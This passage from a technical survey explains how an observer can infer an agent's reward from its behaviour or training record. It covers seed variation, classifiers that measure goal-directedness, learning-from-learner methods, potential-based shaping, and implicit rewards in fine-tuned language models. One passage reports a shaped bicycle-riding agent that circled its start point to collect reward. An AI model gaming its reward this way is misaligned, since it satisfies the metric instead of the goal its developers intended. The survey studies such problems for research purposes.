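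The earlier menu study also found differences between training runs. In the original model, agents had learned to look at the top item first and then jump to the fifth, where a new group of related items began. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues repeated the training three times, and none of the runs clearly reproduced this jump. They concluded that several strategies were probably almost equally good and that Q-learning could settle on different ones. They left strategies out of their discussion and reported only results they could repeat. That is sensible for studying menus, but if the observed agent was itself trained, those differences are part of the likelihood.

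Fitting a smooth surrogate does not solve this. For the versions that use a likelihood, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski fit the surrogate to the log-likelihood. If different runs give different results, the fitted curve tends towards the average of the log-likelihoods, but the observer needs the logarithm of the average likelihood. In the near and far example, averaging the logarithms gives odds of about $2 \times 10^{17}$ to one for $R_N$, because the 70% of runs that settle on F have such low likelihoods that they outweigh the 30% that fit well. The version based on approximate Bayesian computation has a similar weakness, because it assumes that results at each parameter value follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes runs that match either closely or not at all.

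An observer can avoid the first error by training several agents at each parameter value and averaging their likelihoods before taking the logarithm. This multiplies the computation needed. In the menu study, trying 100 values of a single parameter took 20 hours on 40 processor cores, with one training run per value. With 20 runs per value, the same analysis would take about 16,000 core-hours.

### Training a classifier to compare rewards

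An observer can also avoid calculating the probability of each action. Suppose the observer trains equal numbers of agents on two rewards, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and then trains a classifier to tell from an agent's behaviour which reward it had. A perfect classifier would give $R_1$ the probability

$$c(D) = \frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_1) + P(D \mid R_2)}$$

and rearranging gives the likelihood ratio:

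$$\frac{P(D \mid R_1)}{P(D \mid R_2)} = \frac{c(D)}{1 - c(D)}$$

If each training example contains all the observed episodes from one agent, and the agents have different seeds, this ratio averages over seeds. In the near and far example, a perfect classifier given 20 trips to N would assign $R_N$ a probability of 0.77. A classifier given one episode at a time would produce odds of 2.9 to one for each episode, and multiplying those odds across episodes would repeat the pooling error.

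In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use the same rearrangement to measure how far a policy looks like the product of pursuing some goal. They therefore compare classes of rewards rather than single goals. In one class every state has a random reward, and in the other only a small share of states do. A high ratio suggests that the agent had a sparse reward, but doesn't indicate which states were rewarded.

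They tested this in Taxi, a small simulated world with 500 states in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 Q-tables on random rewards from each class, for 10,000 episodes each. In the sparse class, only 1% of states had a substantial reward. They then trained 40 classifiers on the resulting policies, and the classifiers predicted the class of held-out policies well.

It was less clear what the classifiers had learned. Xu and Rivera describe Taxi's normal reward as somewhat sparse, but when they tested the classifiers on policies trained with it, the classifiers confidently put those policies in the dense class. This may be because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas an agent with a random sparse reward can return to the same rewarding state repeatedly.

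In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. No goal of the kind they had in mind would explain this behaviour, yet the classifiers gave the damaged policies about the same ratings as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same after they swapped the actions in a way that mostly preserved whether the taxi moved or stayed put, so the classifiers may have been relying on how often the taxi stayed put. Xu and Rivera describe their generalisation tests as inconclusive.

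They also worried that a classifier might detect how much training a policy had received, so they refined half the policies in each class with a search algorithm to make this harder. The same problem could arise when comparing two specific goals. If agents learn one reward more slowly, signs of incomplete training are evidence for that reward, provided the simulated agents trained for as long as the real one. If the real agent stopped earlier, the classifier could mistake its lack of training for a sign of the slower reward.

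Fifty agents per class is also a small sample for this purpose. A failure that affects 5% of runs would appear in only two or three of the fifty. Recording more episodes from the same agents would not help, and it could make the classifier look better than it is. If episodes from one agent appear in both the training and the test data, the classifier can succeed by recognising that agent. The observer should put all of an agent's episodes in either the training data or the test data.

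### One policy for a whole range of rewards

Another way to reduce training is to give the agent the reward parameters as an input and vary them during training, so that it learns to behave appropriately for each setting. The observer can then get a policy for any reward in the range by changing the input.

Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020) do this in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*. They hypothesise that an animal acts rationally given its own mistaken beliefs about how the world works, which would explain why animals often behave in ways that look suboptimal. They train one network whose inputs include parameters for the reward and for those beliefs, then adjust those parameters to maximise the probability of the observed actions.

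This replaces hundreds of training runs with a single long run. Because the likelihood now changes smoothly with the parameters, the observer can also calculate which small change to them would improve the fit, instead of choosing new values by trial and error.

But the network is trained with only one seed, so it doesn't show how much training runs differ. Any error in the network may also affect many rewards at once, and the observer could mistake that shared error for a feature of the rewards.

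Training several such networks would show some variation, but not necessarily the variation found among the agents the observer is trying to model. An agent trained only on $R_F$ can get stuck at N because it never finds the way to F. A network also trained on rewards given only at F will learn that route and can use it when its input is $R_F$, so it should get stuck at N less often. To capture the real failures, the observer would have to train agents separately on many rewards and then fit a model to their policies, with an extra random input to represent the seed.

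### What each method costs

| Method | Training required | Evidence needed | Treatment of seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents per candidate | $n$ runs for each reward | The observed agent's actions | Averages over them |
| Markov chain with estimated likelihoods | At least one run per step, possibly thousands | The observed agent's actions | Averages over them |
| One Q-table per goal (Amado and colleagues) | 500 episodes per goal | States and actions, even if some are missing | Uses one run |
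| Imitation (Elhadad and colleagues) | 5 to 240 seconds per goal in a small grid | Part of a route, plus demonstrations for every goal | Merges demonstrators into one policy |
| Surrogate (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski) | 200 to 1,000 parameter values, one run each | A summary, such as the time taken | Treats differences as noise |
| Classifier (Xu and Rivera) | 50 runs per class of rewards | The agent's full policy | Averages over them, within each class |
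| One policy for many rewards (Kwon and colleagues) | One long run | The observed agent's actions | Uses one run |

The methods that average over seeds are practical for small agents. In the simplified maze described earlier, training 20 agents on each of five candidate rewards would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. For the 32-billion-parameter coding model, the same number of runs would be very expensive.

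This approach is impractical for the largest language models. A developer may devote a large share of its computing power to training one such model, so it could not repeat the process 100 times to find out how often each reward leads to each kind of behaviour. An outsider would also need the training data and the details of every training stage. Developers can repeat the process with smaller models, but these may fail at different rates or in different ways.

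Developers could repeat only the last stage of training, starting each run from the same saved model. Like the restarted runs that Töpperwien and colleagues compared, these runs would miss any variation that comes from earlier stages.

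## Using a record of the agent's learning

Simulating training takes a lot of computation, partly because the observer has to guess what happened to the agent while it learned. A record of the agent at several points during training provides some of that history. It can also let the observer distinguish between rewards that lead to the same final policy.

### What a change in behaviour can reveal

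In the near and far example, seeing the agent always go to N favours $R_N$ by 3.3 to one, because 98% of runs on $R_N$ settle there and so do 30% of runs on $R_F$. Suppose that runs on $R_F$ settle on N exactly when the agent never reaches F while exploring, and that 30% of runs miss F under either reward. The final policy of an agent that settled on N doesn't show whether it ever reached F, but a record of its learning does. If the agent never reached F, the odds are about even, since every such run settles on N under either reward. If it reached F and still settled on N, the reward was almost certainly $R_N$, because this happens in 68% of runs on $R_N$ and, under these assumptions, in none on $R_F$.

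Giles and Chan give a simpler example. An agent chooses between actions A and B. Normally A gives an apple and B a banana, but with probability $\varepsilon$ the outcome is switched. The observer sees two choices and wants to know which fruit the agent prefers.

A planner knows which fruit each action tends to give, so both of its choices are evidence of its tastes. A learner starts with no reason to prefer either action, so only its second choice is evidence of its tastes. It will tend to repeat its first action if it liked the fruit it got and to switch if it didn't.

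In an invented example, suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, $\beta = 2$, and the learner's estimate for an action moves all the way to the value of the fruit it received. The agent chooses A, gets a banana, and chooses A again. A learner would repeat A with probability 0.88 if it prefers bananas and 0.12 if it prefers apples, so the odds are 7.4 to one for bananas. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an observer who assumes a planner would instead infer odds of about 600 to one for apples, because a planner that wanted bananas would rarely choose A twice. The observation model therefore changes both which goal the observer infers and how confident the observer is.

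The learner's reaction is equally informative at every value of $\varepsilon$. The planner's choices become less informative as $\varepsilon$ rises towards 0.5, where both actions give each fruit equally often and the planner has no reason to prefer either. Giles and Chan find that the planner's choices are more informative than the learner's reaction when $\varepsilon$ is small, and less informative when it is large.

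### Replaying the record under each candidate reward

To infer a reward from a longer record, Giles and Chan keep one simulated learner for each candidate reward and take them all through the agent's actual history:

1. Give every simulated learner the same initial estimates.
2. Calculate how probable each one makes the actions in the next recorded episode.
3. Multiply the probability of each candidate reward by the result, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
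4. Work out what the agent would have earned in that episode under each candidate reward, and update each simulated learner accordingly.
5. Go back to step 2 for the following episode.

Write $D_i$ for the $i$-th episode and $\pi^R_i$ for the policy the agent would have at the start of it, if $R$ were its reward and it had lived through all the earlier episodes. The likelihood is then

$$P(D_0,\dots,D_n \mid R) \propto \prod_{i=0}^{n}\;\prod_{(s,a)\in D_i} \pi^R_i(a \mid s)$$

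This method doesn't average over seeds, because the simulated learners never explore for themselves. The record already contains the lucky and unlucky moves that made averaging necessary. The observer therefore needs only one pass through the record for each candidate goal, instead of many new training runs.

The formula is exact only if the observer knows the initial estimates and has every episode the agent learned from. An observer who didn't know a neural network's initial weights would still have to average the whole product over their possible values.

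Giles and Chan tested the method on simulated agents that keep a table of estimated action values, all starting at zero, and choose actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to them. The agents differ in how they update the table. A Q-learner moves its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the next state. A Direct Evaluation learner moves it towards the sum of the rewards in the rest of the episode. TD($\lambda$) lies between the two: $\lambda = 0$ gives the first rule and $\lambda = 1$ gives the second.

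In the 5×5 grid, one cell is a hole and two others each have a whole-number reward from 0 to 4, giving 25 candidate reward functions. At $\beta = 2$, the Q-learner could reveal more about its reward function than a planner with the same $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the planner revealed more because it took a nearly optimal route every time.

They also generated random environments with three to six states. A single episode from a Q-learner was less informative than one from a planner, but 200 episodes from the learner were more informative than 200 from the planner, and the learner's record usually became the more informative one within the first 30. Giles and Chan explain that a planner's episodes all show what the best behaviour is, while a learner's show how it evaluates its experience so far. With Direct Evaluation, the early episodes were especially informative, because a choice is easier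 to trace to a particular experience when the learner has had few of them.

These comparisons assume that the observer has the right model. An observer who mistook a learner for a planner, or the reverse, ended up giving the true reward barely more than its prior probability of 4%. The early episodes misled the observer most, and inference improved as the learner's behaviour approached a planner's. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise a task before recording their demonstrations.

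Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. When the agent's true $\lambda$ was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% after 181 episodes. Only the most extreme mismatches did about as badly as assuming the agent was a planner. This is encouraging for an observer who knows roughly how an agent learned, although every observer in these tests knew $\beta$ and the initial estimates. Other methods assume less about the learning rule. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the learner has low regret.

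### Rewards that share a best policy

Developers sometimes add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, which is called shaping. These rewards can produce behaviour the developers didn't intend. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes a report on an agent learning to ride a bicycle. The agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but received no penalty for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

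The slides present a paper of the same name. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state. For each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives an additional

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

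An agent gains extra reward by moving to a state with a higher potential, but loses it again if it goes back. If the potential $\Phi$ is zero at the end of an episode, the discounted additions to the reward sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore changes by the same amount, and driving in circles earns nothing extra.

By the same reasoning, shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the differences between action values in a state, which shaping leaves unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational planner therefore behaves identically with and without the shaping, so no amount of observing its behaviour can reveal which reward it has.

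Giles and Chan tested whether an observer could identify an agent's reward from a record of its learning. They built an environment with four states and three actions, chose a reward, and made three shaped versions of it. The observer had to pick the true reward from these four. It learned nothing about which was correct from 500 episodes of a planner's behaviour, but after 500 episodes from a Direct Evaluation learner with $\beta = 5$, the probability it gave the true reward approached 100%.

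A one-step choice shows why this works. In the unshaped version, action A pays 1 and action B pays 0, and the episode then ends. Giving the starting state a potential of 2 lowers both payments by 2. Suppose the agent tries A first, its estimate for A moves all the way to what it received, and $\beta = 2$:

| Payment for A and B | Initial estimates | Estimates for A and B after trying A | Chance of choosing A next |
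|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 88% |
| −1 and −2 | 0 | −1 and 0 | 12% |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 12% |

In the first two rows, A is better by 1, so a planner would act the same way in both. The learner has not yet learned this difference. In the second row, its estimate for A falls below zero after it tries A, while its estimate for B is still zero, so it switches to B. It eventually learns that B is worse and returns to A. The final behaviour is the same under both rewards, but the temporary switch to B is evidence for the shaped one.

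However, the third row matches the second. A learner without shaping also switches to B if it begins by expecting 2 from every action. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that this always happens. Take a Q-learner with estimates $Q$ that receives the shaped reward, and another with estimates $Q + \Phi$ that receives the plain reward, $r$. After the same experience, the second learner corrects its estimate in proportion to the error

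$$r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

Rearranging this gives

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

which is the first learner's error. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their estimates continue to differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. If they choose actions according to the differences between the estimates in a state, as most reinforcement-learning agents do, their behaviour has the same probabilities throughout training. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms.

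A record of learning can therefore distinguish shaped rewards only if the observer knows something about the initial estimates. An observer who knows they were zero can rule out the third row, but one who thinks initial estimates of 0 and 2 are equally likely can't use the switch to B to decide between the second and third rows, and more episodes won't help.

Wiewiora also notes that initial estimates strongly affect how quickly an agent finds a goal. If the estimates are too low, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Shaping can therefore change how often a training run of fixed length fails. Frozen agents from many runs could provide some evidence about shaping too, even though shaping doesn't change the best policy.

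### Inferring the reward from two successive policies

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer a reward from the difference between an agent's policy before and after an update. They assume that the agent gets a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied, equal to $1/\beta$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. They also assume that the agent improves its policy in a particular way, called soft policy improvement. The agent works out $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$, the action values of its old policy $\pi_1$, with later bonuses included. It then adopts the new policy

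$$\pi_2(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities in each state add up to one. This looks like the Boltzmann-rational model, but the values are those of the agent's old policy instead of the best one.

Taking logarithms shows that the new policy reveals the old policy's action values, up to a constant for each state:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$$

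The action values in turn contain the reward. By definition, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a' \sim \pi_1}\Big[Q^{\pi_1}(s',a') - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_1(a' \mid s')\Big]$$

The observer can't see $Z(s)$, so they use the left-hand side of the previous equation in place of the action values, then solve for the reward:

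$$\bar R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi_2(a \mid s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot \mid s')\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence compares the old and new policies in the next state. Leaving out $Z(s)$ shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount, as potential-based shaping does. The inferred reward $\bar R$ is therefore the true reward plus a shaping term with potential $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(s)$, and it has the same best policy as the true reward.

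In the one-step example, suppose an agent that chose between A and B at random now chooses A 88% of the time, and $\beta = 2$. No state follows the choice, so the second term is zero and the formula gives rewards of −0.06 for A and −1.06 for B. The difference of 1 is correct, but rewards of 1 and 0 would have produced the same update as rewards of −1 and −2. This learner calculates the exact value of its old policy before each update, so it never has a wrong initial estimate that could reveal the shaping.

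If the agent has finished learning, the two policies are the same and the KL term is zero. An observer who wrongly assumed that $\pi_2$ was final would leave this term out, and so misjudge actions that lead to states where the policy is still changing.

Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid where the observer knew both policies exactly. The first policy was random and scored −19.7. The second, one improvement later, scored 0.72. The observer used these two poor policies to recover a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

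Usually an observer sees only behaviour and has to estimate the policies from it. Each update also introduces its own shaping, so Jacq and colleagues fit one reward to all the updates, together with a separate shaping term for each. In the same grid, they gave the observer 1,000 state-action pairs per update from four kinds of learner. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement, with the wrong value of $\beta$. The scores are averages over ten runs:

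| How the agent learned | Updates observed | Agent's best score | Score with the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration, a related method | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The method worked fairly well even when its model of learning was wrong, though it did not beat the Q-learner. These scores measure whether the inferred reward is useful for training, which is a weaker test than whether it is correct.

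Jacq and colleagues then tested their method on simulated robots trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, new agents trained on the inferred rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three tasks. On the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the score was −0.99. This robot often fell over early in training, and they suggest that the observer may have inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. They did not test this explanation.

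*Multiagent learning from learners* extends the method to several agents learning at once in a shared game and uses the inferred rewards to predict how each agent's policy will improve next. Researchers can use these predictions to check an inferred reward when nobody knows the true one.

### Inferring the reward from changes in the policy's parameters

Many agents learn by adjusting their policy's parameters in the direction that increases their return fastest. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, by Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, shows how to infer the reward from these adjustments.

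They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of parcels an agent delivers and the number of collisions it has. The weights, $w$, are what the observer wants to find. For a policy with parameters $\theta$, the feature expectations $\psi(\theta)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so the expected return is $w$ multiplied by $\psi(\theta)$. The Jacobian, $\Psi$, is a table showing how quickly each total rises as each parameter increases. With a step size of $\eta$, one update changes the parameters by

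$$\Delta = \eta\,\Psi\,w$$

The observer knows everything in this equation except $w$. For example, suppose the step size is 0.1 and the two parameters change by 0.2 and 0.05:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix} = 0.1 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w_1 \\ w_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row of the Jacobian shows that raising the first parameter increases deliveries but not collisions. This row gives $0.2 = 0.2\,w_1$, so a delivery is worth 1. Raising the second parameter increases deliveries and collisions equally. The bottom row gives $0.05 = 0.1\,(w_1 + w_2)$, so a collision is worth −0.5. The second parameter rose less because the extra collisions cancelled half the benefit of the extra deliveries.

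If the observer doesn't know the step size, the same update could also come from a step of 0.2 with weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The observer then can't determine the overall scale of the weights, but can still tell that a delivery is good, a collision is bad, and a delivery matters twice as much.

With several updates and noisy measurements, no set of weights will fit perfectly. The observer can choose the weights that minimise the total squared error, which are

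$$\hat w = \Big(\sum_t \eta_t^2\, \Psi_t^{\top}\Psi_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \eta_t\, \Psi_t^{\top}\Delta_t$$

This solution exists only if the matrix in brackets is invertible. It is not invertible if some combination of features amounts to potential-based shaping, which changes every policy's return by the same amount and so doesn't affect the direction of improvement. Ramponi and colleagues can still get an answer by adding a penalty on large weights, but the penalty then determines how much shaping the inferred reward contains. Once an agent has reached its best policy, its parameters stop changing, so its updates also provide no information about its reward.

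In practice, the observer has to estimate the Jacobian from recorded episodes. In a grid with five regions worth different rewards, Ramponi and colleagues found that when this estimate was accurate, one update was enough to recover the weights. When the observer had only five 20-step episodes per update, it needed several updates.

An observer without access to the parameters can estimate them by behavioural cloning, which trains a copy of the policy to choose the same actions as the agent. The observer then alternates between estimating the step sizes and the weights until both stop changing. Using this version, Ramponi and colleagues recovered the weights from four kinds of learner in the same grid, even though some did not learn by following a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the learner that followed a gradient and needed more updates for two of the others.

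The gradient method also found a good reward for the hopping robot, but its comparison with the rival method was uneven. Ramponi and colleagues gave their own method two relevant features, the distance the robot moved and the effort it used, while the rival method had to learn a reward with a neural network.

Sivakumar and colleagues also work only from behaviour, but they represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't need to choose features. Their main difficulty is that an agent's policy changes between episodes, so there is little data on any single version of it. They group consecutive episodes into bundles and clone one policy per bundle. A larger bundle provides more data but mixes policies that differ more. They then train the reward network so that the updates it implies match the changes from one cloned policy to the next.

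The method was tested in a 7×7 grid where an agent earns a reward of 20 for reaching a goal in the corner and loses between 2 and 5 in other cells. The record contained 5,000 episodes in bundles of 15. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned an average of 57.8, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 episodes, recorded long before the original agent finished training, were enough to recover the rough shape of the reward.

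The cloned policies need not have the same structure as the agent's network, but a poor choice can make the results worse. The agent's network had 16 units in its hidden layer. Clones with 8 or 24 units worked as well as clones with 16, but clones with 32 led to an average of only 46.9. The observer also had to know the agent's step size.

When Sivakumar and colleagues trained the reward network ten times on the same record, the estimates varied most for cells the agent had rarely visited, since the agent's updates contain little information about those cells.

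### What each kind of record leaves ambiguous

The methods need different records and leave different rewards indistinguishable:

| Assumed learner | What the observer needs | Rewards the observer can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Updates estimates from each episode (Giles and Chan) | Every episode in order, and the initial estimates | Those that pay the same for everything the agent experienced |
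| The same, with unknown initial estimates | Every episode in order | Also those that differ by potential-based shaping |
| Soft policy improvement (Jacq and colleagues) | Behaviour before and after an update, $\beta$ and the environment's dynamics | Those that differ by potential-based shaping |
| Follows the exact gradient (Ramponi and colleagues) | Parameters or behaviour before and after an update, and the reward features | Those that differ by shaping or, if the step size is unknown, by scale |

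Gaps in the record affect these methods differently. In the robot experiments, Jacq and colleagues ran 32 copies of the environment in parallel and showed the observer the behaviour from only one. That was enough for their method, which needs the policy from before and after an update but not the experiences that caused the change. Giles and Chan's algorithm would go wrong if it replayed the same record, because its simulated learners would miss 31 of every 32 episodes that shaped the real agent. A developer who wants to use replay later has to save all the training episodes and the agent's initial state. For the other two methods, saved copies of the policy from before and after an update can be enough.

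## Inferring the reward behind a fine-tuned language model

The methods in the previous section infer a reward by comparing an agent before and after an update. The same idea suits language models, because developers sometimes release versions from both before and after reinforcement learning. If training penalised the model for moving away from the earlier version, a short formula recovers the reward from the difference between the two.

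### The best policy under a penalty

A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt. During reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Many developers also subtract from the score a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of answers that the reward function can score accurately, and it stops the model from giving a single high-reward answer every time.

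Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first part is the expected reward. The second is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the model and the reference. To find the best policy, define

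$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \ln Z(x)$$

and substituting that into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

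Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

This resembles the Boltzmann-rational model, with a whole answer as the action and $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The two would be identical if the reference model gave all answers equal probability. But here the exponential form follows from the training objective, and the developer chose the temperature, so an observer who knows $\lambda$ doesn't have to fit a parameter for irrationality. A low-reward answer also isn't necessarily an error, because the best policy still gives such answers if the reference model gave them often enough.

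Each reward has only one best policy. If training reaches that policy, the seed makes no difference, and each additional answer is independent evidence about the reward, as in a planner model.

### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and an observer can look up the log-probability of any answer under both models. Fine-tuning raised answer A and lowered answers B and C:

| Answer | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change | Implied reward, plus a constant |
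|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −14 | +6 | 0.6 |
| B | −18 | −19 | −1 | −0.1 |
| C | −9 | −11 | −2 | −0.2 |

The implied reward for A is 0.7 higher than for B. An observer who ignored the reference model and applied the Boltzmann formula to the final log-probabilities would get a gap of 0.5, because B started out more probable than A. That error is moderate, but the observer would also conclude that C earned 0.3 more than A. In fact C earned 0.8 less, and it is common because the reference model already gave it a high probability.

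The constant, $\lambda \ln Z(x)$, is the same for every answer to a prompt but can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The observer can therefore tell which medical answers earned more reward than others, but not whether answering medical questions earned more than writing poems. An unknown $\lambda$ leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, as an unknown step size does.

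### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that training reached the best policy. If training stopped when A and B had moved only half as far, the implied gap would be 0.35 instead of 0.7. An observer could still rank the answers correctly if every answer had moved by the same fraction, but some answers may change much sooner than others.

Clipped updates can contribute to this. PPO removes most of the incentive to change a probability by more than a set ratio at a time. A's probability rose by a factor of about 400, which would take 33 updates of 20% each. Some developers also adjust $\lambda$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, so the starting value may not be the right one for the formula.

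Training also scores only the answers that the model writes. Before fine-tuning, the model would have written A about once in 485 million attempts, so the developer almost certainly never rewarded A itself. A's probability must have risen because of what the network learned from other answers, so the implied reward of 0.6 partly reflects how the network generalises.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to train models without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes pairs of answers that people have compared and raises the log-ratio of the preferred answer relative to the other. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) examined how well log-ratios from DPO-trained models generalise, and found that they predicted preferences consistently worse than a reward model trained for that purpose.

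*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap to the log-ratio's sensitivity to wording. Their analysis shows that raising the log-ratio of one answer may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can even lower it. In tests on six language models, the log-ratios were less robust than dedicated reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. The language models learned from preference pairs, so the results may not apply exactly to models trained by reinforcement learning.

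Log-ratios can also contain information that samples are unlikely to reveal. Razin and colleagues trained a model to distinguish correct routes through a network, which visit every point once, from incorrect ones. Its log-ratios were higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, yet the model never wrote a correct route itself. Similarly, A has the highest implied reward in the table, but the fine-tuned model gives it only about once in 1.2 million attempts, so an observer who can only collect answers would have almost no chance of noticing it.

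Many models go through several stages of training. Suppose a developer trains on reward $r_1$ with penalty $\lambda_1$, then uses the result as the reference for training on $r_2$ with penalty $\lambda_2$. If both stages reach their best policies, comparing the final model with the original gives

$$\ln \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \frac{r_1(x,y)}{\lambda_1} + \frac{r_2(x,y)}{\lambda_2} + \text{constant}$$

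The observer recovers a mixture of the rewards, weighted toward the one with the smaller penalty. If the developer instead kept the original model as the reference in both stages, the best policy for the second stage would not depend on $r_1$. A real training run may not reach that policy, and in Brown and Young's mazes the preferences from earlier stages did persist.

The observer may not have the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues lacked one for DPO, they trained a substitute on the preferred answers. The observer could try something similar, but small errors add up over long answers. If the substitute's log-probability is wrong by 0.02 per token (a word or part of a word), the error over 350 tokens could reach 7, enough to cancel the gap between A and B.

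Some recent training uses no penalty. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares language models trained on correct rewards with models trained on random ones, and its runs with correct rewards set the penalty coefficient to zero. The formula would then give every answer the same reward, regardless of what the developer rewarded. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, and which one a run approaches depends on the training procedure and the seed. The observer therefore needs a training-run likelihood again.

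Even a coefficient above zero does not guarantee that training penalised departures from the reference model. The random-reward runs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* use a coefficient of 0.01, but the term it multiplies treats the reference model's log-probabilities as constants when calculating each update. A different reference model would give the same update, so the paper does not interpret the coefficient as a pull towards the reference. An observer who put 0.01 into the formula would include a penalty that the training did not apply.

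### Recovering a reward that the researchers know

To test how well an observer can recover a reward, researchers fine-tune a model on a known reward and then try to infer that reward from the model's answers. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using PPO with a penalty and a reward from a toxicity classifier.

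Their inference method treats the fine-tuned model's outputs as expert demonstrations and the earlier model's outputs as inferior ones, and does not use the formula. It then fits a score, calculated from a language model's internal representation of the text, so that the demonstrations score higher. The penalty for ranking a pair wrongly is twice the gain for ranking it correctly.

The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly better than the classifier that had supplied the training reward. They are therefore useful toxicity detectors but not exact copies of the training reward, since a copy would have repeated that classifier's mistakes. The smaller model's figure is hard to reconcile with Joselowitz and colleagues' own error analysis, in which its recovered reward correctly classified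 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of toxic ones. That would be about 75% accuracy on their balanced test set.

Rewards with similar accuracy also differed in what they encouraged or discouraged. Fitting the smaller model's reward for 60 rounds produced 60 versions, and Joselowitz and colleagues examined eight that all classified well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text.

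Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. They also repeated the whole process starting from fine-tuning runs that had gone badly. The table shows how often each model produced toxic text in response to a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 seeds for the models trained by reinforcement learning:

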